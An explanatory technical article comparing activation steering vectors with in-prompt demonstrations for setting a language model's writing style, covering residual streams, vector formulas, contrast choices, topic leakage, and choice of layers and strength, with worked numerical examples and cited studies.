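# Steering a language model's style with vectors computed from examples, compared with demonstrations in the prompt

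## Two ways to set a model's style from examples

A large language model continues a text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment, picking one, appending it and repeating. Style is how a text expresses its content, including its tone, word choice, sentence rhythm and formality. With examples of a style, a user can often get a model to adopt it at least partly without retraining. The usual method is to put the examples in the prompt, which is the text that the model continues. The newer method is activation steering, which some papers call "activation engineering". A short computation turns the examples into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the software that runs the model adds this vector to the model's internal state during generation.

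### Three abstracts by one author

Suppose a user has an outline of a new paper and three abstracts by one scientist, and wants an abstract for the paper in that scientist's style. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried both methods.

For the prompt method they pasted the three abstracts in ahead of the outline, with an instruction to apply the author's vocabulary, sentence structure and rhetorical patterns. Nothing else changed. The vector method took more steps:

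1. For each of the three abstracts, the model wrote its own abstract of the same paper from an outline, in its default style.
2. The researchers ran both versions through the model, recorded its internal state for each, averaged over the words, and subtracted the default version's average from the author's.
3. They averaged the three differences.
4. The model then wrote the new abstract from a prompt that asked only for a standard academic tone and did not mention the author, while the software added the averaged difference to its internal state.

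The two texts in each pair describe the same paper, so the subtraction should cancel most of the subject matter and leave the style. To form these pairs, the vector method needs an outline of each of the three old papers in addition to the abstracts used in the prompt.

### What the vector is added to

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector of fixed length (2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in this model. The list of numbers by which the model represents a token at a given layer is that token's **activation**. A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, and the running total for each token is the **residual stream**. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models,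 gives the rule in a form that comes down to this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, and the two added terms come from the layer's two components. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers, and note that whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Adding a vector from outside works because later layers receive it as one more term in a sum that already has dozens, and it persists by default.

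The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. **Attention** is the component that moves information from one token to another. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer, computes three things from the activations: a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each one before it. The match between query and key fixes how much weight each value gets:

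output for token i = Σ w(i,j) · value(j), summed over all j ≤ i

w(i,j) is proportional to exp(query(i) · key(j) / √d)

The weights add up to one, and d is the length of the key. Because j ≤ i, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and adds it to the context for the tokens that follow.

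*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) explains that prompting adds token representations and steering modifies existing ones, and that both changes reach later tokens through attention. With the three abstracts in its prompt, a model can draw on several hundred extra tokens of the author's prose at every step. (The longest prompt in the experiment grew from 1,851 tokens to 2,740 when it included examples.) A steered model instead has an average of the differences between the author's abstracts and its own, so it has no access to the author's exact phrasing, which may be an advantage or a drawback.

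### Demonstrations are not instructions

**In-context learning** is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in the prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers fixed in training. The term spread with the 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In it, Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model with as many worked examples as fitted into its context, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"), with a single example ("one-shot"), and with only a description of the task ("zero-shot").

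A **demonstration** is an example of the wanted behaviour placed in the prompt. Brown and colleagues normally used pairs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Demonstrations of style often include only the output. The prompt in the author experiment contained finished abstracts without their outlines, so it showed how the output should sound but not how to turn an outline into such an abstract.

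Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" without taking a position on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, leans towards recognition and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge that the model gained in pre-training. If that view is right, there is some reason to expect a vector to do part of what demonstrations do, since it too would only have to bring out an ability the model already has.

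An **instruction prompt** describes the wanted behaviour in words, without examples. Much of the literature compares steering only with instruction prompts, and those results may not hold for prompts that include examples. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) derived vectors for positive and negative sentiment from a collection of 542,000 restaurant reviews. It compared them with a prompt made up of the user's question followed by "Write the answer in a [...] manner", with the name of the style filled in. This is a reasonable test of whether a vector beats a short request, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done with a dozen of the same reviews in the prompt.

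Some methods fall between these two. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, included STYLL as one of their baselines. In STYLL, a model lists descriptions of the style of an author's text, then uses that list to guide its rewriting. The examples shape the output through these descriptions.

### The steering equation

In its general form, steering is one line of arithmetic:

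new activation = old activation + λ × vector

or, in symbols close to those of Konen and colleagues, a′(x) = a(x) + λv, where a(x) is the activation at some layer for input x. A **steering vector** v is a fixed offset added to a model's activations during generation to shift its behaviour. When the purpose is to change how something is said and not what is said, it is a style vector. The multiplier λ is the steering strength; other papers write it as c or α. With an activation of only two numbers, (1.0, −0.5), a vector (0.2, 0.4) and λ = 2, the new activation is (1.4, 0.3). A λ of zero gives back the unsteered model, and a negative λ pushes the other way.

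The vector v does not depend on x, so every steered token gets the same adjustment, whatever the model is writing. Popp and colleagues count this as a drawback. Attention to a demonstration is more selective, because each new token's query produces its own weights over the example text.

Steering leaves the user's prompt and the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Only the vector needs to be stored, which for the three abstracts meant 2,560 numbers at each of three layers. Steering requires access to the model's activations, to read them when computing the vector and modify them when applying it, whereas demonstrations require only the ability to enter text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that access to activations is often unavailable when a model is deployed as a black box.

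### From single sentences to sets of examples

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the phrase "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They had the narrower aim of finding out whether a vector could make an unmodified model produce one chosen sentence. Using the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, they started with a vector of random numbers and adjusted it by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, until adding it made the target sentence as probable as possible. When they added the vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced the target sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences.

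Subramani and colleagues made a style vector by averaging vectors that each yield a single sentence and so are of no use as a style on their own. They subtracted the mean vector of 100 negative review sentences from the mean vector of 100 positive ones, then added the difference, scaled by λ, to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at λ = 1 but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0. The earliest style offsets therefore had the same problem with strength as later ones.

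They also took a lot of computing to produce, because every example sentence needed its own round of optimisation. When Konen and colleagues repeated the procedure on a 7-billion-weight model, it took 150 hours to process the restaurant reviews and produced 470 usable vectors per layer. Recording plain activations took at most eight hours per dataset and covered every sample.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", through a model, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the result while the model continued a different text. The model had continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Another vector, built from the word "weddings" and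 an empty prompt, brought wedding vocabulary into more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without it. Weddings are a topic rather than a style. The subtraction captures whatever differs between the two texts, so whoever picks them has to make sure they differ only in style.

A single pair of prompts gives limited information about a style, and between 2023 and 2024 several groups began computing vectors from whole sets of examples. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the activation differences over pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour. Konen and colleagues took the average activation over all texts in one style and subtracted the average over the texts in the other styles. They did this for sentiment, six emotions, and Shakespearean against modern English. *Comparing Bottom-Up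 and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compares two further designs, both intended to capture the effect of a prompt's demonstrations in a vector. In-context vectors come from the activation differences between contrasting demonstrations and are added at every layer. Function vectors come from the few attention heads that most affect performance on the demonstrated task. These designs allow a direct comparison between vector and prompt, because the same examples could be used for either.

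### What someone choosing between them needs to know

It is hard to establish whether steering changes a model's style, because style is often tied to subject. The classifier that Popp and colleagues used to recognise authors picked the right one far more often than chance even for abstracts written with no information about the author, since scientists tend to keep to their own topics. A steered model's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the unsteered model's score.

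A vector can carry subject matter as well as style, as the weddings example shows, and applying it strongly can make the model repeat itself. Tran and colleagues therefore scored how well the output preserved meaning separately from how well it matched the style. They also measured how many words the output shared with the author's sample. This changed how they interpreted the prompting results, because simple prompting had scored high on style largely by copying the sample.

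An experiment can show whether demonstrations would have done as well as vectors only if it gives both methods the same examples and checks both for copying. Comparisons with a one-line instruction cannot show this. Brumley and colleagues concluded that neither in-context vectors nor function vectors could replace in-context learning in general, because each worked only on certain kinds of task. However, their main charts compare the steered model with the same model with no demonstrations in its prompt, so they show where the vectors help but give little evidence of how far they fall short of the examples they came from.

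## Computing a style vector from a set of examples

Most style vectors come from the same five steps:

1. Collect texts in the wanted style.
2. Choose texts to contrast them with, such as texts in other styles or neutral versions of the same content.
3. Run both sets through the model.
4. Record the activations at one or more layers, either at one chosen token or averaged over many, so that each text gives one list of numbers per layer.
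5. Combine these lists into one vector per layer.

Computing a style vector takes little computation. Rimsky and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. It is harder to decide what to use as a contrast and which activations to record, and the formulas for the last step show why these decisions matter so much.

### Three formulas and a small example

Write a⁺ for the activation of a text in the wanted style and a⁻ for the activation of a contrast text, both at the same layer. For n styled texts and m contrast texts, the **mean difference** is

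v = (1/n) Σ a⁺(i) − (1/m) Σ a⁻(j)

The two sets can differ in size, and no text needs a partner in the other set. Sometimes, though, the texts come in **contrast pairs**. A contrast pair is two texts that differ in the wanted property and, ideally, in nothing else. One can then subtract within each pair and average the results:

d(i) = a⁺(i) − a⁻(i)

v = (1/n) Σ d(i)

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) points out that both formulas give the same vector on the same set of pairs. Pairing therefore helps because whoever builds the pairs has to give both sets the same content, and it does not change the calculation.

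The remaining formula uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the pair differences, it gives

v = the vector u of length 1 that maximises Σ (u · d(i))²

This is the uncentred version of PCA. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean difference d̄, so it maximises Σ (u · (d(i) − d̄))². Subtracting d̄ can be harmful here because it removes the shift that the pairs have in common.

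Take an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, and three plain texts with their formal versions:

| | Plain | Formal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Text 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Text 3 | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Mean | (1, 0.67) | (3, 1.67) | (2, 1) |

Averaging the last column or subtracting one column mean from the other gives the same mean difference, (2, 1). The uncentred principal direction is about (0.87, 0.50), three degrees from the direction of the mean. Centring subtracts (2, 1) from the three differences, leaving (0, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). These vary only in the second coordinate, so the centred principal direction is (0, 1). It has no component in the first coordinate, although every formal text is exactly 2 higher there than its plain version.

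*Representation Engineering* (2023) prevents this in one of its variants by flipping the sign of every second difference before applying PCA, so that the differences average out to roughly zero and centring removes little. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) include each difference twice, once with each sign, so the average is exactly zero and PCA gives the same direction as it would without centring. PCA still doesn't determine the vector's length or its sign, since u and −u fit equally well, so the user has to choose both separately.

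Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to every contrast activation, gives the smallest average squared distance to the styled partners. In the example, adding (2, 1) to the plain texts' activations leaves an average squared distance of 0.67, while adding (0, 1) leaves 4.67. The theorem covers only distances between activations, so the vector that minimizes them may not be the best at changing the text.

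Experiments on the text itself give less uniform results. Im and Li tested four formulas on seven behaviours, such as refusing requests, using the same model, layer and token position for each. The mean difference gave the wanted answer the highest probability on all seven. For refusal, that probability was 88%, compared with 64% for PCA of the differences. A plot for one behaviour showed PCA failing as it did in the invented example, with the positive and negative activations differing along a line almost perpendicular to the PCA vector.

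But Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, got slightly better results with centred PCA of the differences than with the mean. On Gemma-2-9B, with the best source of activations, PCA succeeded in 83% of cases and the mean in 77%. The two results are compatible, because if pairs shift in one direction by different amounts, as with (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 1.5), the centred principal direction is the shared direction. Whether PCA works therefore depends on how the shifts vary, which a user usually doesn't know in advance. The mean difference doesn't depend on this variation and remains a common default. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, uses it for its own vectors.

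### Vectors from contrast pairs

In contrastive activation addition, Rimsky and colleagues build pairs of texts from multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and two answer options, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the model's activation at that final letter in each text, subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over hundreds of pairs to get the vector. During generation, they add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

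Since the two texts differ in a single token, almost everything unrelated to the behaviour cancels, but the difference between the answer letters does not. The activations the researchers plotted always separated by whether the token was "A" or "B", in addition to any separation by behaviour. If the wanted answer were always option A, the average would contain this letter difference. Putting the wanted answer under A half the time averages it out.

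These tests covered behaviours such as flattery, refusal and made-up facts. Style is spread over a whole text and has no equivalent of the answer letter, so a style vector needs longer texts and a rule for choosing which tokens to read.

In-context vectors apply the same idea to demonstrations. Brumley and colleagues, who adopted the method from Liu and colleagues, explain in an appendix that the construction starts with k pairs, each with a negative and a positive example. They say methods of this kind either average the activation differences or take the principal direction of those differences. The software adds the result at every layer and token position, whereas contrastive activation addition normally uses one layer.

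Brumley and colleagues used two kinds of pair. For changing tone, they paired each sentence with a rewritten version. They had GPT-4 remove the insults from 1,057 toxic sentences, and had it shorten 1,000 one-star reviews to at most 25 words and then turn each into a positive review. For word tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, both texts contained the same question. The positive text ended with the right answer and the negative one with a random string of one to five words, so that the difference would reflect the link between question and answer. How well a vector worked depended heavily on how the pairs were formatted. For each task, they tried several values of k and several strengths and reported the best vector.

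### Konen and colleagues' vectors from labelled texts

Large collections of text with style labels are easier to find than contrast pairs. Konen and colleagues used three to steer Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that follows instructions. The first was the restaurant reviews. The second contained 5,000 Reddit comments that each fit one of six emotion categories: sadness, joy, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. The third contained 18,395 sentences from Shakespeare and the same number of modern translations.

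The researchers mainly compared vectors recorded from activations with vectors trained by the older, sentence-by-sentence method of Subramani and colleagues. Even with only three layers and sentences of at most 50 characters, training took about 100 hours for the emotions and 150 each for Shakespeare and the reviews. It produced 89 usable vectors per layer for the emotions and 491 for Shakespeare. Recording took eight hours or less and worked for texts of any length.

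Before steering, the researchers checked whether the activations contained information about style. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a text's style from an activation alone, and scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the reviews, the probe scored at least 0.97 from the third layer onwards and was almost perfect at layers 18 to 20. For Shakespeare, its best score was 0.96 with recorded activations, compared with 0.80 with trained vectors. Trained vectors did better on the 89 emotion sentences for which both kinds existed, scoring 0.82 at layer 19 compared with 0.74 for recorded activations, but the researchers suspected that this was due to the small sample. They chose layers 18 to 20 for steering, but noted that a probe can succeed even if the same vectors can't change the output.

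To test that, they wrote 99 prompts. Fifty asked for a fact, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 left room for opinion or feeling, such as how to define happiness. Automatic classifiers scored the sentiment and emotion of the answers. On the open questions, the vectors shifted the scores towards the target, and the recorded vectors had a stronger effect than the trained ones. Positive sentiment was easier to induce than negative. The factual answers hardly changed. The paper gives sample outputs for Shakespeare instead of scores, so the evidence for writing style in the narrower sense is much weaker than for emotion.

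The baseline, a one-sentence prompt with no examples, had almost no effect on sentiment but a clear effect on emotion. Where the vector did better, the advantage may have come from the information in the labelled texts rather than from the use of a vector. Demonstrations in the prompt would also have provided that information.

The same group later tested its method on human readers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026). They built emotion vectors for a Llama-3 model from 53,994 Reddit comments and had 190 people rate the steered texts. Steering strength had a large effect on perceived emotion for disgust and fear (effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.54) and close to zero effect for surprise (0.04). Disgust and fear had the fewest comments (881 and 814), while surprise had 5,839, so having more examples evidently wasn't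 enough to make surprise easy to steer. Other groups have managed with far fewer examples. Ye and colleagues, for instance, made each of their vectors from 16 source prompts.

### What to contrast the examples with

Without the contrast, the average activation of the styled texts makes a poor style vector, because most of it is common to all text. When Ye and colleagues steered Gemma towards seven styles, including happy, angry and emoji-heavy, the plain average succeeded in 51% of cases and the mean difference in 97%, with both computed from the same source texts.

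Contrasting one style with all others requires only a labelled collection. If the classes differ in size, the way they are averaged affects the resulting vector. Diallo and colleagues average within each emotion first and then average those results, so that every emotion counts equally. If they had pooled all the comments, the contrast would have been largely with joy and neutral text, which together make up more than two thirds of the collection.

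Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, subtract the average of all class means, including the target's own, from the target's mean. With C classes, including the target in the average leaves the vector's direction unchanged and multiplies its length by (C − 1)/C. In all three models they tested on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards named concepts, this contrast did better than one with a single set of neutral texts.

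Subtracting examples of the opposite style gives a different vector from subtracting neutral examples. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* distinguishes bipolar comparisons, such as positive against negative, from unipolar ones, which compare the presence of a property with its absence. Subtraction removes whatever the two sides share, so subtracting happy texts from angry ones would remove anything that marks a text as emotional in general, while subtracting neutral texts would keep it. The bipolar vector is therefore the natural choice for moving along the scale from one pole to the other, but it may lack part of what is needed to make flat text angry.

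One person's style often has no opposite, so the contrast is usually a model's own version of the same content, as with the three abstracts. Zhang and colleagues get this version by giving a model the same task that the user had, such as writing a review. They used GPT-3.5 to write the neutral answers and then steered a Llama-2 model, and they report that the choice of neutral writer made little difference. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same kind of contrast and averages over the tokens of each answer before subtracting. This kind of contrast suits steering well because the vector points from the model's default style towards the person's. However, the content doesn't match exactly, because a user's review contains opinions and details that no model could infer from the task, and these remain in the difference.

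### How topic gets into the vector

The leak follows from the formula. For example, the invented activations above could have a third number, equal to 1 for texts about law and 0 for texts about cooking. If both texts in each pair are about the same topic, the third number of every difference is 0. If all the formal texts are about law and all the plain ones are about cooking, the mean difference becomes (2, 1, 1), and steering with it adds legal content along with formality.

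Konen and colleagues found this in their own output when they steered towards positive sentiment and asked what a typical family's day was like in 1980. The model described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a great variety of flavours at dinner. They attributed the focus on food to the restaurant reviews used to compute the vector. But both the positive and the negative texts were restaurant reviews, so the common topic should have cancelled out. One possible explanation is that happy customers write about the food while unhappy ones write about the service, which would make food part of the difference between the two sets. The paper does not test this. Still, the example suggests that drawing both sets from one source may not be enough, and that topics have to be equally common in both.

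Xenos and colleagues measured the effect by planting a topic in the data. They took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its texts from a single group. The ordinary vector's score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306, a loss of 46%. The vector's cosine similarity to the direction of the planted topic was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so it had become mostly a topic vector. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which confirms that the topic had caused the loss.

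That correction requires knowing which topic to remove. The method Xenos and colleagues propose instead looks for directions in which the target class varies a lot and the other classes vary little, and discards the part of the vector that lies outside them. With S for a class's average squared spread around the common centre, they compute

A = S(target) − r × average of S over the other classes

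and keep the k directions in which A is largest, where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other classes. In the planted-topic test this vector scored 0.543 and had a similarity of only 0.07 to the topic, although the method used no topic labels. It needs enough texts per class to estimate the spread, so it suits a labelled collection better than a handful of samples by one author.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) creates pairs from existing texts. For each token in the positive texts, the method finds the token in the negative texts with the most similar activation and subtracts that activation. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so by comparing near-identical tokens, the method aims to leave only the difference in context.

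### Which text to run and which tokens to read

Each text has to be reduced to one activation vector per layer, and the choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of contrast. Ye and colleagues tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 20 targets in four groups: styles, everyday objects to mention, refusal, and nonsense answers. They took activations from a prompt that asked for the behaviour, from that prompt followed by an answer showing it, or from the answer alone, using either the last token or the average over all tokens. Another language model judged the steered outputs and counted one as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

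| Source text | Tokens read | Success, all tasks, three models | Success, styles only, Gemma, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 48% | 93% |
| Prompt only | Average | 33% | 95% |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 25% | 69% |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 43% | 97% |
| Answer only | Last | 22% | 79% |
| Answer only | Average | 20% | 67% |

The overall figures are low partly because they average over weaker formulas, including the one without a contrast. In these figures, the last token of a bare prompt did best and the answer alone did worst, although only the answer sources contain the behaviour. Averaging over the answer alone is close to what Konen and colleagues did with their labelled texts. For styles on Gemma, however, three of the six options are within four percentage points of each other, and the best of them uses the prompt and the answer together.

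Someone who has only sample texts may be unable to describe the style in words, as the prompt-only source requires, and running the samples alone gives the answer-only source. The user could instead write a plausible question or outline for each sample and run the two together. On Gemma's style tasks, putting a prompt before the answer raised the success rate of the averaged activations from 67% to 97%, although the prompts in the experiment also described the style.

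Ye and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model is doing at each token. At the end of a prompt, the model is about to produce the behaviour, and the activation there contains what it needs to do so. After the behaviour has appeared, the activation may show only that it has happened. Style falls between these cases, because a model halfway through an angry answer has already expressed anger but still has to continue in an angry tone.

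To separate the two, they used 16 tasks that are complete once the model gives the answer, such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors computed from activations just before the answer steered far better than vectors computed from activations averaged over a text that included the answer. They also took the vectors computed from prompt and answer together and removed the component along the direction found at the end of prompts. This reduced success from 52% to 31% on Gemma, with similar drops on the other two models.

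The researchers built prompts that stopped just short of the target behaviour and took a vector from the last token. The prompts contained an instruction, three demonstrations, or both. Vectors from prompts with both succeeded in 39% to 64% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 16% to 28% for vectors from demonstrations alone. When a second model scored the same outputs more leniently, the figures were 86% to 92% with both and 72% to 83% with demonstrations alone. The size of the gap therefore depends on the judge, but under either one, vectors from demonstrations were weaker without the instruction.

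All these scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so they show how well each source of vectors can work with tuning. The researchers separately chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, and the vector from the last token of a prompt still scored higher than the vector averaged over the answer on every model.

The activation at the end of a prompt also reflects the question and the format of the conversation. To remove their influence, Ye and colleagues ran the same final question and half-finished answer without the instruction or demonstrations, and subtracted the resulting activation. Using this baseline instead of an ordinary set of negative prompts raised the success rate of the averaged vectors from 60% to 86% on Gemma, from 58% to 73% on Qwen and from 35% to 55% on Llama.

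## Choosing the layers, duration and strength of the shift

Using a style vector requires choosing which layers receive it, which tokens it applies to and how large λ is. These settings depend on one another. A λ that works when the vector is added at one layer can ruin the text when it is added at thirty. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched over layer and strength together for 20 concepts and found that the best combination differed from concept to concept. Some concepts worked over a wide range of settings, while for others a small change in layer or strength made the result much worse. A failure at one layer and one λ is therefore weak evidence that a vector doesn't work.

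### Measuring the size of a shift

The size of a shift depends on the vector's length as well as λ, so a λ of 3 in one paper can produce a smaller shift than a λ of 0.5 in another. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, doesn't rescale its vectors after subtracting the averages.

The angle by which the shift turns the activation is easier to compare. Before attention or the MLP reads an activation, the model rescales it to a standard length, so these components respond mostly to its direction. For a vector at right angles to the activation,

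tan(angle) = λ × length of vector / length of activation

In a made-up example, an activation has length 40 and the steering vector has length 12 and is at right angles to it. At λ = 1, the shift is 0.3 times as long as the activation and turns it by about 17 degrees. At λ = 3, the ratio is 0.9 and the activation turns by about 42 degrees. Rescaling the result to length 40 also shrinks the activation's original content. At λ = 3, the sum has length √(40² + 36²), or about 54, so rescaling leaves the original content at 40/54, or 74%, of its former size. At λ = 1, it keeps 96%.

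Zhu and Zhu account for this by scaling every vector to a length of 1, then multiplying it by the average activation length at that layer and by a factor of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, factors of 0.1, 1 and 10 turn the activation by about 6, 45 and 84 degrees.

### Why middle layers often work best

Many researchers apply the shift between the middle of the model and two-thirds of the way through, partly because later layers are needed to turn it into words. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for steering at layer 40, which leaves half the network to act on the shift.

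Very early layers pose a different problem because the model may not have formed the style yet. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six personas, such as humorous and passionate, at every layer of two models and compared their directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction drifted through the early layers, changed sharply when layer 20 added its attention output, and then stayed stable to the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp change came at layer 14. When they added the vectors to the output of one component at a time, the persona became much stronger only at those attention layers, or at layer 19 for one Qwen persona. They traced most of the effect to three attention heads in each model, and steering only those heads harmed coherence less than steering the residual stream.

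The results in *PERSONA* (2026) are consistent with this. Among layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of the same Qwen model, layer 20 gave the best result for eight of ten personality traits. However, the test used the same λ at all five layers, which can produce different angles, so part of layer 20's advantage could come from the size of the shift.

The middle layer is only a starting point. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to redirect what two small models wrote about named entities. Steering the middle layer had no effect on either model, but steering a layer chosen by a simple diagnostic worked on both. The diagnostic converts each layer's activations directly into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last layer, and checks whether the concept already shows up in them.

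A poor choice of layer can also be worse than no steering. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B towards answers that a conscientious person would give. Steering early layers had little effect and steering layer 15 improved the model's score, but steering some other layers lowered it below the unsteered score.

### Finding a layer without testing them all

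The layer where styled and unstyled texts are easiest to tell apart may not be the best one to steer. Konen and colleagues chose layers 18 to 20 in much this way, after training probes. Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a single layer on six personality traits, using the probability of the answer that fits the trait as the score. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the layer with the best separation scored 61%, against 64% for a random layer and 64% for no steering. In Llama-3-8B, it did about as well as steering at a random layer. Their own method uses how widely the differences between paired examples are scattered, and one version of it scored 72% on Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-7B, no method moved the score more than one percentage point from the unsteered 85%.

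Robertson and colleagues use the agreement between pairs instead. At each layer, they subtract the activations within each pair at the last token of the prompt, then compute the average cosine similarity between these differences. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, they came within 5% of the best score after trying 8.2 settings on average, down from 13.7. The shortcut noticeably hurt 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100, so it doesn't replace a test on generated text.

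### Why shifts at several layers accumulate

Diallo and colleagues steer every layer, and the in-context vectors method does too. These shifts add up because the residual stream carries each one forward to later layers. The vector recorded at layer 16 already contains most of the difference at layer 15, since layer 16 only adds an update. Adding both vectors therefore applies nearly the same shift twice.

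In the invented example, ten additions at λ = 1, all in the same direction and none scaled down, total 120, three times the activation's length. The activation turns by 72 degrees, and after rescaling, its old content is less than a third of its former size. Dividing λ by ten would reduce the total to that of a single addition at λ = 1.

Vectors from different layers are not parallel, but they are similar enough for their lengths to largely add up. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) studied Llama-3 and Aya, which each have 8 billion weights. The effective layers formed a band in the middle of each model, where the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama-3 and 0.61 in Aya. Three vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.65 add up to a length of 2.6, compared with 3 if they were parallel and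 1.7 if they were at right angles.

Each test question asked for the yes or no that would fit a personality trait. For one trait, Llama gave the fitting answer with a probability of 82% without steering and 89% with steering at the best single layer. Steering at the three layers with the largest individual effects, each at full strength, lowered the probability to 74%. The probability rose to 98% when the researchers chose three layers separately for each question, but they chose them using the correct answers, which nobody has in ordinary use.

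Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested a rule that sets λ to 1/√K when K layers receive the vector. This keeps the size of the total shift constant only if the layers' vectors are at right angles. With a similarity of 0.65 between the vectors, three layers would still add up to about 1.5 times a single shift, so λ needs retuning whenever the number of layers changes. Popp and colleagues saw author-style accuracy collapse when they steered all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B.

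### Which tokens to steer

A shift can apply to the prompt's tokens, to every token the model generates, or to a single token. Rimsky and colleagues steer every token after the user's prompt, whereas *Steering Awareness* describes a single shift at the prompt's last token. A single shift can affect the whole reply, because later tokens attend to the changed activation and to the words it helped produce.

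Zhu and Zhu asked how close this comes to adding words to the prompt. Their first result concerns one attention head. With a(j) as the weight of token j before the weights are scaled to add up to one, the head computes

output = Σ a(j) · value(j) / Σ a(j)

Adding a prompt token p after the last token t brings a(p) · value(p) into the upper sum and a(p) into the lower one. A shifted t can have the same effect without p if it satisfies two conditions:

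a′(t) = a(t) + a(p)

value′(t) = [a(t) · value(t) + a(p) · value(p)] / [a(t) + a(p)]

Suppose t has weight 3 and value 2, p has weight 1 and value 10, and all other tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 0. With p in the prompt, the output is (6 + 10) / 8 = 2. If p is removed and t is shifted to have weight 4 and value 4, the output is still 16 / 8 = 2.

A single shift has to meet both conditions, although it changes the token's key and value together. The proof builds the shift from two parts. The first moves t's activation towards p's by the fraction a(p) / [a(t) + a(p)], which gives the right value. The second is in a direction that changes the match between key and query but not the value, and its size is chosen to give the right weight. The theorem requires that such a direction exist. A head's value usually has far fewer numbers than the activation it comes from, so many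 directions leave the value unchanged.

The theorem holds the query, the other tokens' activations and the layer fixed. It also leaves out the rescaling of activations and the encoding of token positions. In a running model, a shift at one layer changes the queries and activations at later layers, so the theorem does not show that a steered model and a prompted model behave alike. With several attention heads, there may be no single shift that suits all of them.

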